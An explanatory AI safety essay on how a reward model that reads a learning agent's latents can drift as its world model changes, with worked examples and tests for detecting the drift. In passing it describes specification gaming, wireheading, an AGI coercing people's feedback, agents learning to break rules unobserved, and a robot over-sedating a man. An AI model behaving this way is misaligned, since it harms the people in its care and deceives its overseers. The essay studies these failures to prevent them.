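# Reading a reward model off the changing world model of a brain-like AGI

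## What reward, value and world model mean in a brain-like AGI

Brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual work people can do and would learn throughout its life using algorithms similar to the brain's. The goals it learned would depend on its reward function, the part of the program that scores what happens. Programmers could write that function by hand or train it on human judgements. A trained reward function needs a description of the situation as input, and the richest one available is the agent's own internal representation of the world, which changes as the agent learns. It is an open problem in AI safety whether a reward function can keep the same meaning while its input changes.

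Suppose a household robot cooks, cleans and looks after an elderly man. During its first year, its makers show human raters pairs of short recordings of its behavior, ask which they prefer, and train a reward model on the answers. The reward model's input is the robot's latents, the internal numbers it uses to encode what is going on around it, instead of the raw camera images. The reward model works well, so the makers don't update it after the first year. By the fifth year, the robot has learned that the man sometimes lies on the floor in the afternoon to rest his back, that his new walking frame beeps when its battery is low, and that his daughter's shouting at football matches is harmless. Each lesson has changed the network that turns camera images into latents. When the man falls in the kitchen, the robot understands the scene better than it ever has, but nobody knows whether the old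 reward model still scores helping him above finishing the dishes.

### The design, and the dispute over it

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, describes his design for brain-like AGI in *My AGI safety research* (2025) as a not-yet-invented variation on actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns which behaviour to repeat from a score called the reward. "Model-based" means the program also learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. "Actor-critic" means one component, the actor, proposes actions or plans, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward they will bring.

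In the household agent, the component that predicts is the world model. It includes an encoder, which turns images and sound into latents, and a part that predicts which latents would follow from each possible action. The critic is the value function. It takes real or imagined latents and returns a single estimate of future reward, so the agent can compare plans before acting and choose to help the man up rather than finish the dishes. The reward function scores what is happening now, and the value function learns from those scores.

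Byrnes bases this division on the brain. *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), part of his introductory series, assigns more than 90% of the human brain by volume to a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. Its outputs are useless at first and become useful through learning within a lifetime. The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is a largely hardwired Steering Subsystem that supplies innate drives, such as avoiding pain and eating when hungry. The world model and value function belong to the Learning Subsystem, and the reward function belongs to the Steering Subsystem. Neuroscientists have not settled on this theory. A sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk calls it far from validated in its details, and Byrnes himself writes in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that most evolutionary psychologists would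 probably oppose the idea that the cortex learns from scratch.

A programmer who copied only the learning part would get an agent with no aims. Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which would produce random outputs forever if its reward were always zero. So the source code of a brain-like AGI would have a slot for a reward function, which somebody would have to fill. Byrnes expects early developers to try an obvious reward function, switch the system off when it misbehaves, and try again, as reinforcement-learning researchers have always done. He also expects this approach to start failing catastrophically at some level of capability.

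Byrnes guesses that language models will plateau before they reach AGI as he defines it, and that brain-like designs will then overtake them. He expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could be more or less. His test case, in the announcement of the revised series, is founding a company and growing it over several years to a billion dollars of annual revenue without human help, which he judged far beyond the language models of the time. In December 2025 he conceded that language models had not plateaued, and they have kept improving since.

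The essay *Real AGI*, whose author has studied the brain's complex cognition for more than two decades, takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that deliberate reasoning, reflection and the other capacities language models lack look easier to add than the models were to develop. According to Asterisk, many AI researchers think that large enough language models may need neither continual learning nor an explicit world model. Brain-like AGI is worth studying whoever is right, because of what Byrnes calls his diplomatic argument. Nobody yet knows what form AGI will take, so different people should prepare for different forms, and few are preparing for this one.

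### Learning what is true and learning what to want

A brain-like AGI would run two learning algorithms, one that updates beliefs from sensory input and one that updates desires from reward, as Byrnes explains in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). Hearing that the capital of Uganda is Kampala adds a fact to a person's world model without changing what they want, whereas trying a new activity and finding it very pleasant gives them a new desire. Changes in beliefs and desires are harder to tell apart in behaviour, because decisions depend on both. Once the household agent learns that the pills have moved to the bedside drawer, it goes there to get them, though its desire for the man to have his pills hasn't changed.

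"Desires" is a broad word here. Byrnes uses it, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, for everything that leads an agent to do one thing and not another when it is considering both and could do either. In an actor-critic agent most of that sits in the value function, and the standard way to update a value function is temporal-difference learning. After each step the agent computes an error,

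δ = r + γV(z′) − V(z),

where r is the reward it has just received, V(z) is the value it gave to the latents of a moment ago, V(z′) is the value it gives to the latents now, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. It then moves V(z) by a small fraction of that error. Suppose the agent valued handing the man his tea at 0.2, receives a reward of 1 for doing it, and expects nothing further. The error is 0.8, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the value rises to 0.28. After thirty repetitions it stands at about 0.97.

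Reward and desire can differ. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he does not want to get addicted. His innate reward function might well score smoking highly, but that reward has never updated his value function, which is what his planning uses.

Given enough experience, however, desire learning pulls the value function towards the reward function, including its mistakes. This results in specification gaming, where the agent earns high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Byrnes's example is an AGI that is rewarded partly through human feedback and kidnaps people's families to force them to give good feedback. Wireheading, in which an agent seizes control of its own reward signal, is a special case. Byrnes also does not expect simplicity to favour the intended desire. "Don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading" both require a model of what the other person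 believes, and he is fairly sure that an agent would learn the second one earlier, because it connects directly to something visible, the other person's annoyance. If the household agent's reward model begins in year five to score a tidy kitchen above a man on the floor, the value function will learn to do the same with enough experience.

Stopping some of the learning might prevent this. Byrnes thinks stopping desire learning is worth considering, at least in some situations. He rules out stopping belief learning, because an AGI has to keep learning how the world works to get anything important done. If the makers of the household agent had stopped its belief learning after year one, it would have to deal with the walking frame, a changed prescription and a new grandchild using only its old knowledge and whatever notes it could keep.

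Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares current language models to the man in the film *Memento* who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. Developers train these models before release and can update them only by slow and expensive retraining. The article also ranks incremental learning high among the things that make human workers valuable. Byrnes doubts that a firm that kept pausing its AGI to re-examine it could compete with a more careless firm that let its own run at full speed.

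Stopping only desire learning would not make the year-one arrangement work either. The value function takes the same latents as input as the reward model, so a frozen value function would also apply old weights to changed latents. Byrnes raises a related objection to plans that install a desire once and then protect it. He compares such a motivation system to a building on shifting sand, because concepts are bundles of associations that change as the agent learns.

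### A reward model learned from comparisons

The makers of the household agent could try to write its reward function as ordinary code. But "look after him well" does not translate into code, and Byrnes invites anyone who thinks they can specify human well-being to write something down, so that he can explain how an AI would game it. A reward model avoids the need for a written specification, because it is a function that training fits to people's choices. (It does not avoid the gaming.)

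Raters see behaviour A, in which the agent leaves the dishes to help the man out of his chair, and behaviour B, in which it finishes the dishes first. The reward model gives each a score, R(A) and R(B), usually by adding up its scores for the successive moments of the recording. Training assumes that the probability of a rater preferring A is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If R(A) − R(B) = 1.2, then exp(−1.2) is about 0.30 and P is 1/1.30, or about 0.77. The model therefore predicts that about 77 raters in 100 would pick A.

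Training adjusts R to make the raters' choices more probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. It is 0.26 if the rater picked A, which the model had rated more probable, and 1.46 if the rater picked B. The push on the difference between the scores is also more than three times as strong for B. Over thousands of comparisons, the scores settle at values that predict the raters' choices about as well as the model can.

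The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so a reward of 3 means nothing without the alternatives' scores to compare it with. The comparisons also provide little information about behaviour unlike anything the raters saw. Developers of language models therefore penalise the model for straying far from the behaviour on which its reward model is reliable. Byrnes thinks this penalty is no use for the AGI he has in mind, because that AGI would have to invent and carry out strategies nobody has seen before.

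### Where the reward model gets its input

The formula leaves open what R looks at. There are three candidates:

1. The senses. R takes the camera image and the sound directly. Nothing the agent learns alters this input. But R must then work out from the raters' choices alone what a person in trouble looks like, in every posture and every light.
2. The agent's own latents. R takes z = E(o), where o is the observation and E is the agent's encoder as it stands that day. The new part can be very small, a reward head of one or two layers that maps latents to a single number. In the simplest case the reward is w·z, a list of weights multiplied by the latents and summed.
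3. A separate fixed encoder. R takes F(o), where F is a second network that the makers train once and then freeze. It can supply concepts, and the agent's later learning does not touch it, but it also never learns anything that F's makers did not put there. Brains have something comparable in the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual system that works alongside the visual cortex.

The household agent's makers had good reason to train its reward head on the agent's own latents instead of raw pixels. To predict what people will do next, a world model has to distinguish a man who groans and clutches the table from a man who is stretching, because different things follow. Its latents will therefore probably separate the two even without labels, and a small reward head can then learn to detect "person in distress" from a modest number of comparisons. The camera image contains the same information,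 but images of a man lying on a dark carpet and a man lying on white tiles may share almost no pixel values. A given concept is much more likely to be easy to read off the latents than off raw pixels, though this is not guaranteed.

Latents can also represent events that have not happened. The agent represents a plan it is considering as a sequence of predicted latents, with no camera images. Before a reward model that reads images, or the fixed encoder F, could be used to score the plan, the world model would have to generate images of the imagined future. Any errors in those images would carry over into the score.

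Byrnes argues that reward should depend on the agent's thoughts, even if scoring plans is the value function's job. He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. Under such a function, an AGI in a laboratory that breaks a rule without getting caught loses no reward, so it learns that breaking rules unseen is a good thing to do.

People's compassion does not seem to work like that. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being that offers to give his spouse a bubble tea if he agrees to vaporise a planet of billions of happy aliens. He will never see the aliens, and nobody will ever learn what happened to them. Byrnes says he would refuse, and explains that thinking about the aliens' suffering immediately triggers a negative reward in him, as real as that of stubbing a toe. A reward head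 that reads latents could in principle work the same way, giving the household agent a low score while the agent is still considering whether to leave the man on the floor until his daughter's next visit.

Byrnes thinks rewards that depend on what the agent is thinking are necessary if the AGI learns by reinforcement, but far from sufficient. Curiosity is also such a reward, and he thinks it makes misalignment worse. Rewarding thoughts also allows a new kind of specification gaming, because an agent rewarded for picturing a man safely back in his chair may learn to picture it without helping him.

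Of the three inputs, belief learning changes only the agent's own latents. The same man on the same kitchen floor can produce different values of z in year five than in year one, either because the encoder now arranges the same information differently or because it now divides up the world in a new way. The weights w have not changed, so the reward w·z can differ.

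## How a fixed reward reading fails when the representations change

Several machine-learning systems already compute reward from latents successfully. Their developers either keep correcting the reward head with true rewards or stop the latents from changing. The makers of the household robot did neither after its first year.

### Systems that compute reward from latents today

The robot most closely resembles Dreamer, a family of agents from Google DeepMind that learn a world model and train inside it. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3. Its encoder turns each image into latents, and a small network, the reward predictor, estimates the current reward from them. The actor learns only from sequences of latents that the world model generates, so its rewards are the reward predictor's estimates.

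These estimates stay accurate because the reward predictor keeps learning. A single loss function trains the encoder, the reward predictor and the rest of the world model together, on stored experience that the agent keeps adding to. If the encoder changes, the next batch of training pairs the new latents with the rewards the environment actually gave, and the reward predictor adjusts. Those rewards are easy to get in a video game, because the game's own program computes them, but no program computes how well the robot is looking after the man.

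Dreamer 4 instead learns in stages. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first trained a world model on Minecraft videos, then added a reward head and trained it on the rewards in their recordings. In the last stage, the agent practised in imagination while the main network, a transformer, stayed frozen. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play alone, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. A footnote describes the household robot's problem. Training the whole transformer during the last stage helps slightly more, but the reward loss must then keep running to preserve what the reward head does.

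*Dream to Remember* (2026) trains a small classifier for robots on top of a frozen encoder. The classifier predicts whether an imagined latent state completes the task, and its output serves as the reward. For another world model, A2World, the researchers trained no reward model on the latents because they did not consider the world model accurate enough to optimise behaviour inside it.

Language models also have latents, usually called hidden states or activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the default reward model for language models as a language model with a small linear head that turns the hidden state at the end of an answer into one number. It learns from comparisons between answers, using the Bradley–Terry formula. Reward can also come from the hidden states of the model that writes the answers. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States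 for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues trained a linear reward model on these hidden states to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. It has under 0.005% of the parameters of the reward models they compared it with, and it usually picked better answers. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) builds reward models from a few examples and the activations of a model's attention heads.

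*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used such readings to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, a language model from Google, to retract or correct its own false claims. A larger model with web search graded sample corrections. The researchers trained probes, small networks that predict a property from another network's latents, to reproduce the grades, and used the probes' outputs as the reward. With a second set of probes to flag doubtful claims, and the best of 32 attempts at each correction, the trained model was 58% less likely to make false claims.

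Gemma's hidden states changed as it learned, so Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which processed the text the changing model wrote. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that the latents could also come from a separate model or, as in the household robot, from the model being trained.

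### The same information in different coordinates

Suppose the robot's latents are two numbers, comfort and smile, and the reward head has the weights (2, 0), so the reward is twice the comfort number and doesn't depend on the smile number. In situation A the man is comfortable and smiling, which the encoder represents as (1, 1). In situation B he is slightly comfortable and not smiling, which it represents as (0.4, 0). The reward is 2.0 for A and 0.8 for B, and the difference of 1.2 gives a probability of 0.77 that a rater prefers A.

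Now suppose that later learning turns the latents by 30 degrees. A situation with comfort c and smile s, formerly (c, s), becomes

(c·cos 30° − s·sin 30°, c·sin 30° + s·cos 30°).

Turning these numbers back would recover the old ones exactly, so the encoder has lost no information. The world model can also predict exactly as well as before, provided that its predictor compensates. Write Q for the rotation and f for the old predictor, which takes the present latents and returns the next ones. The new predictor turns the latents back, applies f, and turns the result forward again:

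f′(z′) = Q f(Q⁻¹z′).

Its errors are the old errors turned by 30 degrees. Rotation does not change the length of an error, so the world model's loss is the same as before. Nothing in the loss favours the old directions over the new ones, and the latents can turn as a by-product of learning something else. (DreamerV3's latents include discrete codes. For those the equivalent of a rotation is a reshuffling of the code numbers, which leaves the loss unchanged in the same way.)

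The old reward head still multiplies the first number by 2 and the second by 0.

| Latents and head | A | B | Score of A | Score of B | Probability that A is preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one, head (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.4, 0) | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Turned by 30°, head (2, 0) | (0.37, 1.37) | (0.35, 0.20) | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Turned by 40°, head (2, 0) | (0.12, 1.41) | (0.31, 0.26) | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
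| Turned by 30°, head (1.73, 1.00) | (0.37, 1.37) | (0.35, 0.20) | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

At 30 degrees the head scores the two situations almost equally. They tie at about 31 degrees, and by 40 degrees their order has reversed. In the original quantities, the old head at 30 degrees computes 1.73 times comfort minus 1.00 times smile, although no rater ever objected to the man smiling. Rotating in the other direction would add the smile term instead. A man who smiled without being comfortable, (0, 1), would then score 1.00, against 0.69 for B.

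The damage is reversible. In the last row, turning the head's weights by the same 30 degrees gives (1.73, 1.00) and restores every score, but someone would first have to estimate the rotation.

The robot cannot notice the error, and its value function keeps learning from the wrong scores. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a value probe that is also trained by temporal-difference learning. The probe reads a language model's hidden states, but it learns from a final reward for each answer, and that reward does not depend on the hidden states.

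Some coordinate changes are harmless. Adding a constant to every latent shifts every score by the same amount, so comparisons between scores don't change. Doubling the latents makes the preferences sharper but keeps their order. Rotating latents that the reward head gives no weight has no effect. Any one reward head may give no weight to most of a large world model's latents, so total drift is a poor guide to the damage.

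Experiments on current networks support this, with probes failing after further training in some cases and still working in others. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes on a network that was still training fell to nearly chance accuracy within 1,500 further steps. An affine map (a linear transformation, such as a rotation or stretch, plus a shift) fitted without labels restored their performance in all nine cases, so the information was still there and only its coordinates had changed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes trained on four base models still worked when applied unchanged to successors of those models. Prasad and colleagues moved their reward probes from the frozen Gemma to the trained one and found almost no difference in how well the probes chose corrections, but they compared them over a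 single training run of 360 steps, which taught one skill.

Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used a small network to compute part of a language model's reward from hidden states, taken either from a frozen copy of the model or from the model in training. Over 1,000 steps, the variance of the network's output was 0.002 with the frozen copy and 0.087 with the changing model. The final model's win rate on a standard test of answer quality was 90.8% with the frozen copy and 87.1% without it. The lower win rate is stronger evidence of a problem than the larger variance, which is not in itself an error. The paper is a single-author preprint, and how fast such readings decay in general still has to be measured.

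### Concepts that split, appear or disappear

After a rotation the latents still make every distinction they made before. Learning can also change which distinctions they make.

In the robot's first year, the man looked comfortable whenever he was comfortable, so one latent covered both. In year three, he comes home from hospital on a strong sedative. His face is relaxed and he lies still, but his hip hurts. The world model splits the old concept into two latents, one for looking comfortable and one for being comfortable, because it needs both to predict what will happen when the drug wears off.

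A linear reward head on the new latents scores a situation as

a × (looks comfortable) + (2 − a) × (is comfortable).

In every recording from year one, the two latents have the same value, so the score is twice the old comfort number whatever a is. The heads (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) therefore fit the raters' old choices equally well. The sedated man's latents are (1, 0), so his score is a, which can be anything from 0 to 2 depending on which head the robot has.

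The choice of a affects what the robot does. Suppose it can either give the man another dose of sedative, which results in (1, 0), or spend an hour rearranging his cushions, which results in (0.6, 0.6). The cushions score 1.2 under every head. The sedative scores a, so it scores higher than the cushions if a is above 1.2. If the man later develops Parkinson's disease and his face stiffens, he may be comfortable without looking it. He would then score 2 − a, and if a is high, the robot would keep trying to make him comfortable when he already was.

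If the makers leave the old head in place, a depends on where the world model puts the two new latents. If "looks comfortable" takes over the old latent and "is comfortable" goes somewhere the head doesn't read, a is 2. If the makers retrain the head on the old comparisons, a depends on the training procedure. Gradient descent from zero weights gives two identical inputs equal weight, so a is 1. If the programmers had scaled the "looks comfortable" latent to twice the size of the other, the same procedure would attribute more of the reward to it, and the sedated man would score 1.6. The raters never saw a sedated man, so none of these values reflects what they thought about sedation.

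Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. Fel and colleagues explain that training favours whatever reduces the loss, so it does not favour either of two features that reduce it equally. Similarly, Prasad and colleagues point out that when data is limited, many different reward functions agree with the labels. They argue that very simple probes on features a model has already learned allow fewer wrong solutions. That is a good reason to keep the head small, but the head here has only two weights and the comparisons still do not determine their values.

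A new concept causes a different error. In year four the robot learns to recognise telephone fraud. A friendly caller has been taking the man's savings, but the man enjoys the calls and never finds out. If the world model has added a new latent for fraud, the year-one head has no weight for it. The head scores the situation 2.0 because the man is comfortable and smiling, the same score it would give if the caller were his daughter.

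The world model might instead represent fraud by reusing an old latent that hardly varied in year one. Comparisons train the head only through differences between two recordings, so if a latent has the same value in both, the head's weight on it stays where it started. DreamerV3 starts the output weights of its reward predictor at zero, and with a zero weight on this latent, fraud would have no effect on the reward. With random starting weights, the robot might mildly like or dislike fraud.

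The old head would still catch some new dangers. If the world model predicts that an infection will make the man feverish and miserable by Friday, the head gives the predicted latents for Friday a low score, and the robot has a reason to act on Tuesday. The head overlooks only the harms that never show up in the concepts it already uses.

A world model with limited capacity may also stop distinguishing two situations once the difference no longer helps it predict anything, and then no reward head can score them differently. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* includes a case where one training objective removed information from the latents. Even probes retrained from scratch on the new latents lost accuracy, which would not happen if the latents had only been rotated.

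### Whether values carry over to new situations

Byrnes calls the general form of this problem "concept extrapolation". The associations behind a word such as "helpful" or "flourishing" match in familiar cases but conflict in unfamiliar ones, as looking comfortable and being comfortable did. One of his examples is talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith, which fits some associations of helpfulness very well and others badly. He expects new technology and cultural change to produce much stranger cases.

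A person facing such a case can keep thinking about it and see how their innate social drives respond to each thought. An AGI's response would depend on its code. Byrnes suggests that it might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing until something outcompetes it. It might also abandon the muddled concept and build new ones, which would start with no value attached, leaving it indifferent, as the robot is to fraud.

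Byrnes thinks people tend to underestimate this difficulty because of an illusion. Many words are partly synonyms for "good" or "bad". The same person can be called "firm" or "obstinate", for example, depending on whether the speaker approves of them. "Human flourishing" is another such term. When people are asked whether some odd future society is flourishing, they imagine it from several angles, notice how they feel about it, and say yes if they feel good. The phrase then seems to apply clearly to any future, but only because people consult their own reactions, which an AGI without humanlike drives doesn't have.

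In 2023, Byrnes sketched a plan in which programmers would find the activity pattern that represents "human flourishing" inside an AGI and make human flourishing extremely desirable to the AGI. He called the plan mediocre and said he did not know whether it would lead to a good future. He has since become more pessimistic about it. He does not rule out finding a concept precise enough to survive any change in the AGI's understanding, but he knows of none that would also be safe and useful for a powerful AGI to pursue.

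A commenter on Byrnes's essay on this subject disputes the premise, arguing that much of the morality that matters here is learned from culture and does not come from innate drives. For most of history people lived beside slaves without objecting, and hardly anyone before the 18th century felt the very general compassion that some people feel now. Those who feel it learned the ideas first, and the feeling came later. Language models such as Claude Opus already reason sensibly about fairly new cases, using moral knowledge from human writing and from later training. Humans may be poor at extrapolation themselves, since an ancient Egyptian would probably think badly of a world that has stopped worshipping Ra.

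Byrnes agreed that present language models are basically fine in this respect, because they are trained to imitate human text. He expects brain-like AGI to have no such training. He also doubts that a language model's good answers about science-fiction futures show real extrapolation, because the internet is full of such stories and people's reactions to them. He thinks people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to, for instance by making them want to copy those they admire. But he conceded, in response to part of the objection, that he might have been thinking about the illusion "kinda wrong".

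The reply makes it plausible that an AGI's world model would contain much moral knowledge. The household robot's world model might well correctly predict that people would be appalled by the telephone fraud. But that prediction affects the robot's reward only if the head gives weight to the latent that represents what people would think. A head trained on enough moral judgements in year one might do so, and then later improvements in the robot's moral knowledge would also improve its reward. However, that latent can also split into two, one for what people would think if they knew everything and one for what they will think given what they are likely to find out. The two agree in any set of comparisons where the raters saw everything that mattered.

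### How planning magnifies errors

So far the robot has compared two situations at a time, but an agent that plans may score thousands of plans and carry out the one with the highest reading. Even if the errors average out to zero over all plans, the chosen plan's reading will tend to be too high, because an overestimate makes a plan more likely to be chosen.

Suppose the robot considers 1,000 plans and chooses the one with the highest reading from the reward head. The plans' true rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward head adds an independent error with the same distribution, so the readings have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen plan's reading averages about 4.6. True reward and error contribute equally to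 the spread of the readings, so on average each makes up half of that 4.6, or about 2.3. The highest true reward among the 1,000 plans averages about 3.2, but the robot usually doesn't choose that plan.

With 10 plans, the error in the winning plan's reading would average 1.1, and with a million plans it would average 3.4. If drift doubled the standard deviation of the error, four-fifths of the winning plan's reading would be error, and the winner's true reward would fall from 2.3 to about 1.4.

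In this simple model, more planning still leads to better results, though not as good as they look. But more planning can make results worse if a few plans have very large errors. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is like the extra dose of sedative, with a true reward of −2 and a reading of 8. A robot that considers 10 plans has a 1% chance of finding such a plan, and the true reward of its choice averages about 1.1. With 1,000 plans, the chance is 63% and the average drops to −0.4. With 10,000 plans, the robot almost certainly finds one and chooses it.

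Guo and colleagues' comparison contains real cases of this. A language model wrote several solutions to each mathematics problem, and a reward model picked one. Ministral-8B solved 51.0% of the problems in the MATH test set with a single attempt. When the reward model Starling-7B picked from 4 attempts, the figure rose to 53.8%, but with 64 attempts it fell to 47.0%, below the single-attempt result. On easier problems, with a smaller language model, another reward model dropped from 54.8% to 43.4% over the same range. Each figure comes from 500 problems, so a difference of two or three points could be chance, but a difference of 11 points is hard to explain that way. Most of the other reward models did not fall below the single-attempt result, and Guo and colleagues' own rose from 57.8% to 62.8% on the same MATH problems. None of these errors came from drift, but they show that selecting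 from more attempts can lower accuracy when a reading is wrong for any reason.

The errors from drift are also less random than those in the arithmetic above. After the 30-degree rotation, the old head subtracts a point for every unit of smile in every plan. This might not affect a robot comparing two plans, but one that searches through thousands will tend to settle on plans in which the man is comfortable and doesn't smile. If comfort and smiles varied independently across the plans, with equal spread, the chosen plan would still give him about 87% of the comfort available. After a 90-degree rotation, it would give him no more comfort than the average plan, because the old head would score plans only by how little he smiles.

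Developers already guard against small versions of this problem. *Dream to Remember* ends an imagined run as soon as the success classifier is more than 90% confident, partly so that the robot cannot keep collecting reward for a finished task. This limits how much the agent can gain from an error but does not correct the reading. Learning from the reward can also make the reading worse because, as Fel and colleagues point out, training a model against a reading of its own latents can change the representation.

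## Measuring whether the reading still works

The makers of the household robot can check its year-one reward head without knowing how the latents have changed. They need recordings from year one, the raters' choices about those recordings, and new choices about situations the robot has met since. From these they can compute four accuracy figures that help narrow down what has gone wrong.

### Four scores

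In year one, the makers keep the raw images and sound behind every comparison, because a later encoder can't use old latents. If the world model carries information forward from earlier moments, they also need the minutes leading up to each scene. They save a copy of the encoder. They also set aside some comparisons, say 400 out of 2,000, and never train on them.

A head's accuracy is the share of comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the behaviour the rater preferred. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

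1. Old head, old latents. The year-one encoder processes the 400 held-out comparisons and the year-one head scores them. This is the baseline.
2. Old head, new latents. Today's encoder processes the same 400 comparisons and the year-one head scores the result. The robot's current reward is about this accurate in situations like those of year one.
3. Refitted head, new latents. The makers train a new head on today's latents for the other 1,600 old comparisons, then score it on the same 400. This takes no new judgements.
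4. Refitted head, fresh comparisons. Raters compare new recordings, from situations that did not exist in year one, and the makers score the refitted head on their choices.

Suppose the four scores in year five are 90%, 62%, 89% and 71%. Scores 1 and 2 use the same recordings and the same raters' choices, so only the encoder can have caused the fall from 90% to 62%. Refitting the head brings the score back to 89%, which means that the new latents still contain what the raters' choices depended on, in different coordinates. The refitted head scores only 71% on the fresh comparisons, which suggests that the old choices do not determine how to score the new situations.

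That last inference needs a check, because the fresh comparisons may be harder. When a rater prefers one behaviour with probability 0.77, even a perfect model of the rater is right only 77% of the time. The makers can estimate this ceiling by giving the same comparisons to a second rater. Two raters who each prefer A with probability 0.77 agree about 65% of the time, so agreement near 65% would explain a score in the seventies even if the head has no fault.

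The makers can also train a head on some of the fresh comparisons and test it on the rest. If it gets 88%, the latents contain what the raters care about, but the old labels were not enough to identify it.

Other runs would point to other causes.

| Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 89 | 89 | 88 | The latents have changed little, or only in ways the head ignores |
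| 90 | 62 | 89 | 88 | The coordinates moved, and the old labels still cover what the robot meets |
| 90 | 62 | 64 | 60 | The latents no longer make a distinction the raters relied on, or no longer in a form that a small head can read |
| 90 | 89 | 89 | 71 | The coordinates held, but the new situations depend on something the old comparisons never tested |

The case in the last row is the easiest to miss. For example, scores 2 and 3 can both stay high after the split between looking comfortable and being comfortable. Makers who retested the head only on stored comparisons would find nothing wrong.

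The comparison between scores 1 and 3 has a precedent in research on continual learning, where a network learns one task after another. Researchers had usually measured forgetting by the drop in performance on old tasks, which doesn't distinguish lost information from an outdated reading of it. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) compares the best possible linear classifier for an old task before and after the network learns a new one. By that measure, networks trained without protection against forgetting often lost little, and in long sequences of tasks they sometimes did about as well as networks with protection. This makes a run like the invented one plausible, though benchmark tasks have fixed labels, which "looking after him well" lacks.

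### How many comparisons the test needs

Each score comes from a limited number of comparisons, so luck plays a part. If a head's true accuracy is p and the n comparisons are independent, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n),

and about 95% of measurements fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. At 85% accuracy with 400 comparisons the standard error is 1.8 points and the margin is about ±3.5 points. With 100 comparisons the margin is about ±7. Halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

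Fresh comparisons take raters' time, so score 4 will usually have the widest margin. If score 4 in the invented run came from 100 comparisons, the 18-point gap between scores 3 and 4 would have a margin of about ±9, and the makers could be confident that the gap was real. If score 4 had been 82%, the gap would have been 7 points, which is within its margin of about ±8.

Scores 1 to 3 use the same 400 comparisons, which makes the differences between them more precise. Only the comparisons on which two readings disagree affect the difference between their scores. Suppose the refitted head gets 12 comparisons wrong that the old head got right, and gets 8 right that the old head got wrong. The refitted head then scores 4 in 400, or one point, lower, with a margin of 1.96 × √20/400, about ±2.2 points. With two separate sets of 400 comparisons, the margin would be about ±4.2 points.

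The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent. Ten comparisons judged by one tired rater in one afternoon provide less information than ten from different days. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports intervals from eight rounds of testing and warns that they are too narrow, because any two rounds shared most of their training prompts. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared human texts with AI-written counterparts, and when estimating uncertainty he treated each human text and everything derived from it as one unit. The robot's makers could likewise treat all the comparisons from one day, or from one rater, as one unit.

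### What high scores can hide

If one comparison in 1,000 involves a fall, a set of 400 comparisons has a 67% chance of containing none. A head that got every fall wrong would lose only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on average. To measure accuracy on falls, the makers would have to stage them or collect them on purpose, and report those results separately. Even no errors on 100 staged falls would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

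Plans the robot has never carried out are harder to test, because the raters compare only recordings of what it did. A rare plan with a hugely inflated reading, such as the extra dose of sedative, will probably not appear in 400 comparisons of ordinary behaviour, even if the robot's search would find it. The makers could add the robot's current top-scoring plans to the comparisons, but raters would then have to judge them from a description or a generated video, which may contain errors.

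The test also cannot detect an error that the raters share with the head. Someone watching a recording of the sedated man sees a relaxed face and may well prefer the extra dose. If the head prefers it too, score 4 goes up. To detect this error, we would need a ground-truth signal, such as the man's own answer once the drug has worn off.

The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer* were meant to detect harmful requests, but on the base models they also flagged 29% to 42% of benign requests that sounded harmful. These mistakes were noticed only because a benchmark had labelled the requests safe. If the labellers had also judged requests by how they sounded, the same mistakes would have counted as successes. The labels came from the benchmark's own moderation process, and *Linear Probes Transfer* acknowledges that its conclusions about those prompts are really conclusions about the labels.

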